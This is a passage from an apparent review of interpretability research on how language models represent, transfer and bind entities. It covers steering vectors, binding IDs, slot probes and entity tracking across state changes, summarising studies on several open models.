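Two other choices made little difference. Averaging the vector over sixteen contexts gave no detectable improvement over using a single pair of prompts. Replacing the hidden states at the name gave almost the same error as adding the difference between the two names, with average gaps of at most 0.06 nats. So whatever else replacement copies from the source prompt seems to do little harm when it is done at the name's own tokens and at half depth.

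### Does the new entity answer the new question?

A model that uses a transferred entity properly should move towards "Oracle Corporation" when asked about the developer and towards "Java" when asked about the language. The small models showed little sign of this in plain text. In the first batch, hidden reuse removed 34–62% of the error in the shared part, but its effect on the error in the selective part ranged from a 9% reduction to an 11% increase. The clearest case is Llama 1B, where the transfer removed 49% of the overall error but made the selective part slightly worse, much as in the invented example.

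Typing a new name into a question mostly makes the same answers more likely whatever the question asks, so weak selectivity after a transfer is not necessarily caused by the transfer. In the same batch, the selective part accounted for only 9% of the variation in the real name's effect in Llama 1B, and 38% in Qwen 7B, the highest share of any model.

Hidden reuse worked better in larger models. Across the three batches in plain text, it removed 35–50% of the selective error for Qwen 7B and 20–35% for Llama 8B. With the BOS token, it removed 36–57% for the two Gemma models. Chen and colleagues point out that a constant small push towards each question's own answer would also pass their significance tests, so the size of the effect and the comparison with a different pair of names are better evidence. The different pair removed at most 5% of the selective error for Qwen 7B and Llama 8B.

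A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the question affects how models use the entity. Chen and colleagues recorded, for instance, the change in activations from SLIB to JDeveloper in the two neutral prompts, then added the same change at the name in both target questions. Because the added change is identical, it can't contain a separate instruction for each question. If the answer to the developer question moves towards JDeveloper's developer and the answer to the language question moves towards its language, the difference must come from the questions.

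On all six models, the identical change reduced the selective error in 60 to 83 of the 99 blocks. The average reduction ranged from 0.16 nats for Llama 1B to 1.69 for Qwen 7B, or about a fifth to a half of the selective effect. Random changes of the same size and changes for the wrong pair of names reduced the error by at most 0.22 nats on any model. The result for Llama 1B is not statistically significant under a stricter correction for the number of tests in the whole study.

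This differs from the earlier results for the small models partly because of format, since Llama and Gemma had their BOS token in this experiment. For Qwen 0.5B the format was the same, but the earlier estimates were imprecise. Its selective error fell by 9%, 17% and 22% in the three batches, and none of these reductions could be distinguished from zero on its own. Small models do seem to use a transferred entity selectively, though only weakly, and the tests of separate batches were too small to show it.

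After inserting the change at the name, Chen and colleagues blocked attention from the answer positions to the name in the remaining layers. In Qwen and Llama, only 3–15% of the benefit remained, so the information mostly reaches the answer positions directly from the name. In Gemma, more than half remained, presumably because the information also reached them through other tokens.

### From probabilities to written answers

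How well the effect transfers depends heavily on what is measured. For the first token of the answer, the token-aligned change removed 91–98% of the KL divergence between the model's probability distribution and the one it produces with the real name. The most likely first token was the same as with the real name in 77–89% of cases, compared with 13–44% without intervention.

When Chen and colleagues then let the models write up to 16 tokens, only 5–23% of the answers were identical to those given with the real name.

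Exact agreement can miss successful transfers, because a model can say the same thing in different words. The researchers therefore also checked whether the text contained a correct answer about the new entity. With the new entity's name in the prompt, it did for only 11–39% of the questions, so the models often didn't know the fact or didn't state it in the expected form. On the questions answered correctly with the new name, the transfer also produced a correct answer 81% of the time in Qwen 0.5B, 66–67% in the two Gemma models, 43–46% in Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, and 28% in Llama 1B. The Llama 1B result isn't evidence that the transfer worked, since the model gave such an answer 27% of the time with the old name and no transfer.

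This helps explain the contrast with Wang and Xu's success rates of over 90%, which came from an easier test. Chen and colleagues did not check that the models knew the answers to their questions, intervened at one depth instead of fifteen layers, and compared entire answers instead of first tokens. The two studies are compatible, and together they suggest that a swap is very reliable for the first word of an answer about a well-known fact but much less reliable for a complete answer about an obscure entity.

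The choice of questions also weakens the main measure. In the small models without a BOS token, the median combined probability of all the candidate answers was between about 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 250 million, so the contrast compares two answers the model would almost never write. It still validly measures how the entity affects the output, but a model might respond differently when it assigns the answer a high probability.

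Chen and colleagues list other limits. The later batches contain new entities but mostly familiar relations and wordings, so they provide little evidence about new kinds of question. Changing the relation also changes the wording, so the study can't separate their effects. The protocols were internal rather than publicly registered, and 26 conclusions change if all 223 tests are treated as one family. The models have at most 9 billion parameters, and all the questions are in English.

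### Are these limits specific to entities?

Other kinds of steering vector also have to work in prompts they didn't come from. The closest comparison is the function vector, which represents a task, such as naming a country's capital, rather than an entity, such as the country.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested whether function vectors still work when the prompt is worded differently. Each vector is the average hidden state at the end of prompts with 15 worked examples of a task, minus the average for prompts with no examples. The study covered twelve tasks with eight wordings each, such as "The capital of X is" and "capital(X) =". Testing each vector on the other seven wordings of its task, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, gave 4,032 combinations.

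The change of wording did little damage. These are some of the accuracies for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | Same wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 74% | 74% |
| Capitals | 67% | 63% |
| Past tense | 89% | 79% |
| English to Spanish | 83% | 66% |

Vectors transferred as well between styles, such as from a sentence to something resembling computer code, as they did within a style. How well a vector worked in its original wording was a good predictor of how well it transferred. The accuracies are probably somewhat optimistic, since Nadaf reports results from the best layer and strength for each case. They also measure only whether the answer is right, and a vector could produce the right answer while reproducing half of the effect of the worked examples.

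The similarity between two vectors for the same task barely predicted whether one would work on prompts with the other's wording. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports something similar for behaviours and personality traits in Llama 2 7B Chat, where vectors from seven types of prompt pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well. So if two prompts give different vectors for Japan, one of them isn't necessarily wrong, and steering with both is a better check than comparing their directions.

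A change of model does much more damage than a change of wording. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, applied two such methods to models from 14 families, 36 models in all, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They built new vectors for each model, so the question was whether the recipe transfers. One method was a function vector made from selected attention heads, and the other, called a task vector, copies a hidden state from a prompt with examples. The standard of comparison was the model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt. This table gives the share of combinations of model and task that reached at least half, or at least 90%, of that accuracy:

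| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, tuned settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% |

Even with a search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads, about a quarter of the combinations failed to reach half of the ordinary accuracy. Da Silva and colleagues found no clear pattern in the models' architecture that would explain this. The entity results also vary between model families, but restoring the BOS token removed the largest difference. It would be worth checking how many other failures have similarly simple causes.

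A steering vector's effect partly carries over to a different task. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, extracted vectors for 36 writing styles from answers to short questions, then used them to steer Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B as they wrote summaries and emails. Many styles became weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person writing and the use of headers transferred poorly, while tweet style became stronger. The size of the loss is uncertain because the study used different judges and scoring scales for the two settings.

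Steering in general therefore has the problem that its effects depend on the model, the format and the task. The need for several aligned vectors seems more specific to entities. Researchers take a function vector from the final position of one prompt and insert it at the final position of another. A name can span several tokens, and its effects spread to every token after it, so one vector at a single position cannot replace them all.

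## What happens when the context contains several entities?

If a model reads "Alice is tall. Bob is calm" and a user asks who is tall, it should answer "Alice". To do this, it has to identify both people and keep a record that "tall" goes with Alice and "calm" with Bob. Researchers call the way it keeps this record "binding". A vector that identifies France is enough to retrieve its capital, because the model's weights store that fact. But the information about this Alice's height exists only in the hidden states for this text.

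Word order makes it harder to extract a vector that represents Alice. A vector recorded at her name can't contain her trait, even in the prompt that describes her, because "tall" comes after her name and a token can't attend to later tokens.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models give both members of a pair the same internal label, a binding ID. Most of their experiments used LLaMA-30B and contexts such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France", followed by a matching sentence that puts Bob in Thailand's capital. If the question is which city Bob lives in, the answer should be Bangkok. In their account, the hidden states at the k-th name and the k-th country are roughly

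h(name) = f(name) + b(k)
h(country) = g(country) + c(k)

where f and g carry the identities, and b(k) and c(k) are the two halves of the k-th binding ID. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose ID matches his.

If this is right, exchanging the IDs should exchange the people's homes. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second IDs by averaging over 500 samples with different names and countries, which cancels the identities. They then used this difference to swap the IDs. The table shows how often the model still preferred the answer that the text supports:

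| IDs swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Those of the two names | 0% | 1% |
| Those of the two countries | 0% | 3% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The account predicts scores near zero, because the model now places Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping both pairs of IDs makes the IDs match again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

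The IDs also work across tasks. In the capitals task with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the IDs with ones from a task about coloured shapes. Accuracy was 71%, compared with 88% for IDs from the capitals task and about 31% for random vectors. But they also found a question-answering task that the model solves in another way, so binding IDs aren't universal.

One experiment comes close to transplanting an entity by replacing the hidden states at a name, in every layer, with those at the corresponding name in another context. Suppose Alice lives in Paris in the original context, and the other context begins "Carol lives in the capital city of Peru". After Carol's hidden states replace Alice's, the model answers "Paris" when asked where Carol lives. The swap carries over Carol's identity but not her home, so the model assigns her Alice's home instead.

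Carol's representation had the right ID because it was taken from the first sentence and inserted into the first sentence. If it replaced Bob's in the second sentence instead, it should keep the first ID, and the model should place Carol in Paris with Alice rather than in Bangkok. This is an inference from the swapping results, as Feng and Steinhardt did not test it.

A sum may also be too simple. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that models combine identity and role by multiplication. For a sentence such as "The linguist will see the student", they write the hidden state, up to a linear transformation, as

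h = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

where fᵢ is a vector for a word, rᵢ is a vector for its role (subject, verb or object), and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. "Linguist" then contributes a different vector as a subject than as an object, so the difference between "linguist" and "actor" recorded in one role may not work in the other.

Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B and used it to calculate patches that swap in a different subject. These had almost exactly the same effects as real patches. However, only the subject changed in this test, so the result would be the same if the models used a separate, unrelated vector for "linguist as subject". The formula also worked for combinations of word and role that they had left out when fitting it, which is better evidence.

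### Order, names and pointers

The binding ID seems to be largely a matter of order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, gave Llama2-7B lists of seven boxes and their contents. One list starts with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and the prompt ends with "Box Z contains the". They analysed the hidden states at the box's letter in the final sentence and found a direction along which the boxes line up in the order of the list. They then moved the state for the first box along it:

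x_new = x + αBᵀ(Bx + βv)

Here B projects the state onto a small subspace that contains the direction, v is one step along that direction, β is the number of steps and α is the strength. After one step at layer 8, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone instead of the coffee, and after two steps it answered the map. The third step gave "map" again and the fourth skipped an item, because each place in the list covers a range along the direction rather than a single point.

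Filler words at the start of the prompt hardly changed a box's position along the direction, so the position reflects order rather than distance in tokens. The position also barely depends on whether the text relates the items, since the order was still easy to read when the text only mentioned an apple and Box E as things lying around. However, Dai and colleagues studied the state in the question, so their results don't explain how the model first records the order.

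Representing characters with several attributes takes more than a position in a list. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) uses texts in which, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. In the middle layers of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the state at "Berlin" encodes two numbers, which mark Jose as the second person and "lives in" as the second relation. Together, such states form a grid of people and relations. Shifting one of these numbers in the model's representation of the question made the answer from the neighbouring cell more likely. Grids for different kinds of text are offset from one another, so a vector from one text may need a correction before it can be used on another.

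Order becomes unreliable in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In one of their target prompts, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. They patched the state at the final position, just before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer shows what that state carried:

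- "Jam" means that it carried a position, because Ann comes second in the source and jam comes second in the target.
- "Ale" means that it carried the name, because Ann loves ale in the target.
- "Pie" means that it carried a pointer to the source's own answer.

In lists of 20 groups, position alone controlled Gemma 2 2B's answers at the beginning and end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of them, and many others were items from nearby groups. The name and the pointer help to make up for this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues modelled the score of the i-th candidate as

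score(i) = w_P · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_L · [i = i_L] + w_R · [i = i_R]

where i_P, i_L and i_R are the places that position, name and pointer indicate. N is a bell curve, widest for the middle of the list, while each square bracket is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the model's probabilities, this formula scored 0.95. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating all candidates as equally likely (0.50).

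A pointer works only in a text that contains what it points to. When the source prompt's answer was a word missing from the target prompt, such as "cod", patching in the state no longer made the model produce that word. Patching one layer later did, because by then the state held the answer itself. A state recorded while a model answers a question about a story may therefore contain only a pointer to a place in that story.

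### Two entities on one token

So far, each token has carried information about one entity. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, asked whether the tokens that describe Bob also carry information about Alice. They wrote 10,000 prompts for Qwen3-32B, each describing eight characters, with four sentences per character. Every description implied one of 15 traits, such as "patient" or "brave". They recorded the hidden state after layer 45 of 64 at each full stop.

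An ordinary probe would assume that "patient" looks the same whether it belongs to the current character or an earlier one. Their multi-slot probe drops this assumption. It has several classifiers W_k, called slots, and a router R_e for each character e that determines how much each slot counts at a given token:

α = softmax(R_eᵀh)
p = softmax(Σ α_k W_kᵀh)

Here h is the hidden state and p gives the predicted probabilities of the 15 traits. With one slot, the probe identified 29.7% of traits across all combinations of characters and later tokens. Two slots raised this to 47.0% and four to 56.3%. The slots had no assigned roles, but one specialised in the current character and another in the previous one. The probe identified the current character's traits almost perfectly and the previous character's well. It did much worse on characters further back, except for the first in the list.

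The weights of the two slots are almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11), so "this character is patient" and "the previous character was patient" are nearly perpendicular directions. The similarities between traits also differ between the slots (r = 0.34), so one slot isn't just a rotated copy of the other. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B also have slots for current and previous characters.

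To find out whether Qwen3-32B uses both slots, Bogdan and Lindsey switched to short lists such as "Zed is strong. Alice is tall. Bob is cool." They patched in states from lists where Alice's name or trait had changed places or been replaced, either at the tokens of her own sentence or at those of the next character's sentence:

| Task | Patch in Alice's sentence | Patch in Bob's sentence |
|---|---|---|
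| Say who came after Alice | Changes the answer | Changes the answer |
| Say whether anyone is tall | Changes the answer | Almost no effect |
| Name the tall character | Changes the answer | No effect |

A probe can read from Bob's tokens that Alice is tall. The model uses this information to compare adjacent characters, but not to answer a direct question about Alice. When Bogdan and Lindsey added the direction for "the previous character is uncool" at the word "cool", the model became more likely to report that two adjacent characters had opposite traits. This effect appeared when they changed the input to the MLPs, but not when they changed only what later tokens could read through attention.

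An entity vector recorded at Bob's tokens would therefore probably also contain some information about Alice. Using it in a new story might lead the model to compare Bob with a neighbour who isn't in that story, but should have little effect on its answers to direct questions about the characters. No experiment has tested this.

Some sentences test whether a model can store two bindings on one token. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", the word "food" has to be bound to both Alice's preparing and Bob's consuming. Bogdan and Lindsey had models complete sentences such as "Bob is the one who prepares", where the right answer is "drinks". Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance. Larger models, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, also made frequent mistakes. A model that stored only one of the two bindings on each object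 and guessed the other would get 75%, so a score of 75% doesn't show that a model stores both.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest models from their companies in the test, succeeded most consistently. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the two names come after the object and each can hold its own binding. These results make it unlikely that the weaker models simply had trouble keeping track of four facts.

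Researchers outside the companies can't inspect the newer models' hidden states, so how these models succeed is unknown. The models might store two combined vectors on "food", use slots more flexibly, or put one of the bindings on the next token. The test also required an immediate answer. A model that reasons in writing first can avoid the problem by restating the facts as separate sentences.

### When the facts change

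The state of entities can also change over the course of a text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a box task on Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 2." and ends with "Box 1 contains the".

The models don't seem to keep a running inventory of all seven boxes, as a person might. In CodeLlama, probes at the final "the" correctly identified whether an object was in the box in question nearly 90% of the time, against 50% by chance. Probes for the location of every object in the text stayed below 30%, against about 12% by chance. The model also showed no sign of working through the instructions one after another in successive layers. It appears to collect the relevant information all at once,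 after the question names a box. A failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing, but the patching results and the models' mistakes support the same conclusion.

Tang and colleagues studied objects that an instruction adds to a box. They patched the hidden state at the final token with one from a prompt that had different objects in a different order. In the middle layers, the patch transferred a place in the order, and the model named the object at that place in the target text. The same part of the hidden state encoded this place for objects in the opening list and for objects that came later, so adding an object works much like ordinary binding.

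Removal works differently. The model seems to mark the object itself as removed, regardless of the box. When Tang and colleagues erased this mark at the object's token in early layers, CodeLlama listed the object again. Erasing it at the box's token did nothing, although probes could read it there too. They predicted that models would therefore leave out objects that should still be in a box, and tested this with three kinds of prompt:

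| Prompt | CodeLlama-13B leaves the object out | Llama-3.1-70B leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0, when the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Remove the pill from Box 0, when Box 3 also has a pill | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark in a single layer restored the missing object in 59–74% of the failures on the first two kinds of prompt. It fixed only 24% of CodeLlama's failures on the third, where the order of the instructions also matters.

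*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about swaps. A text might say that Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, then swap the contents. Patching experiments on four Gemma and Llama models of 3 to 12 billion parameters suggest that the models mostly keep their record of the original pairs rather than rewriting it. When asked about Box R, a model uses Box S's binding ID and retrieves "sock" from where the text first mentioned it. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of the answers right. A vector recorded at "Box R" would therefore be a poor way to move the box's current contents into another prompt.

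### Do the surrounding words store the name?

The simplest task is to repeat a name from the prompt. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu et al., 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on this task with 100 famous names and five prompts, such as "Einstein is my friend" followed by a question about the friend's name. The first experiment let the final position read the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 of the model's 36 layers. The model never produced the name when the window was in the first half of the layers. In the second half, one group of layers around layer 20 and another near the end did most of the copying.

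To find out whether the other words also store the name, He and colleagues blocked the final position from attending to the name by setting those attention weights to zero. The final position could still attend to words such as "is my friend", which had attended to the name. Nearly all the answers were wrong, so those words don't seem to hold a usable copy. Chen and colleagues found that later tokens carry part of an entity's effect by halfway through the layers, but the two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues measured the effect on factual answers rather than the ability to repeat a name.

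The surrounding words help the model find the name. When He and colleagues stopped these words from attending to the name, the final position could still attend to it directly, but almost half of the model's answers were another form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompts, the model often gave a wrong name or none at all, because the final position attended much less to the correct name. Letting the surrounding words attend to the name in only layers 5 and 6 reversed much of the effect.

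Descriptions may be an exception. When the final position couldn't read "Einstein", adding "a physicist" after the name led to more correct answers, while adding "a human" or a wrong profession didn't help. He and colleagues conclude that a correct and closely associated description can store the name. They argue that the model couldn't have guessed the name from the description, since Newton was a physicist too. Their argument isn't convincing, because Einstein is an obvious guess for a physicist and Shakespeare for a writer, and guessing would also explain why the other descriptions didn't help. Testing a prompt with the description but no name would show whether the model was guessing.

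### Famous entities and characters in a story

A vector for a famous entity only has to identify it. If the vector comes from a text with several entities, however, it probably also carries a binding ID, which could attach the entity to the wrong attribute in the new text. In Feng and Steinhardt's account, subtracting another entity from the same place in the list should remove it:

(f(Japan) + b(1)) − (f(France) + b(1)) = f(Japan) − f(France)

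Averaging one entity's states over many places in a list should make the ID less specific but would not remove it. Both are predictions from the formula, not published results.

A vector from the name of a character who exists only in the prompt should carry much less information. For Alice, it would contain the name, whatever the model associates with the name from training, and her place in the text. It would not contain "tall" if that word comes after the name. A description before the name, as in "The tall girl is Alice", could leave a trace of the trait in the vector, but it is unclear whether the model would use that trace in another story.

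Moving such a character with her attributes probably also requires moving the states where the text introduces those attributes. For example, Feng and Steinhardt transferred both a name and its country from another context, and the model then gave the right city for the new person. The REMEDI method instead writes the attribute directly into the name's representation.

The same limit applies to new claims about famous people. If a story introduces Einstein and then makes him a baker, a vector from his name should carry over to the next prompt that he was a physicist, but not that he is a baker in the story.
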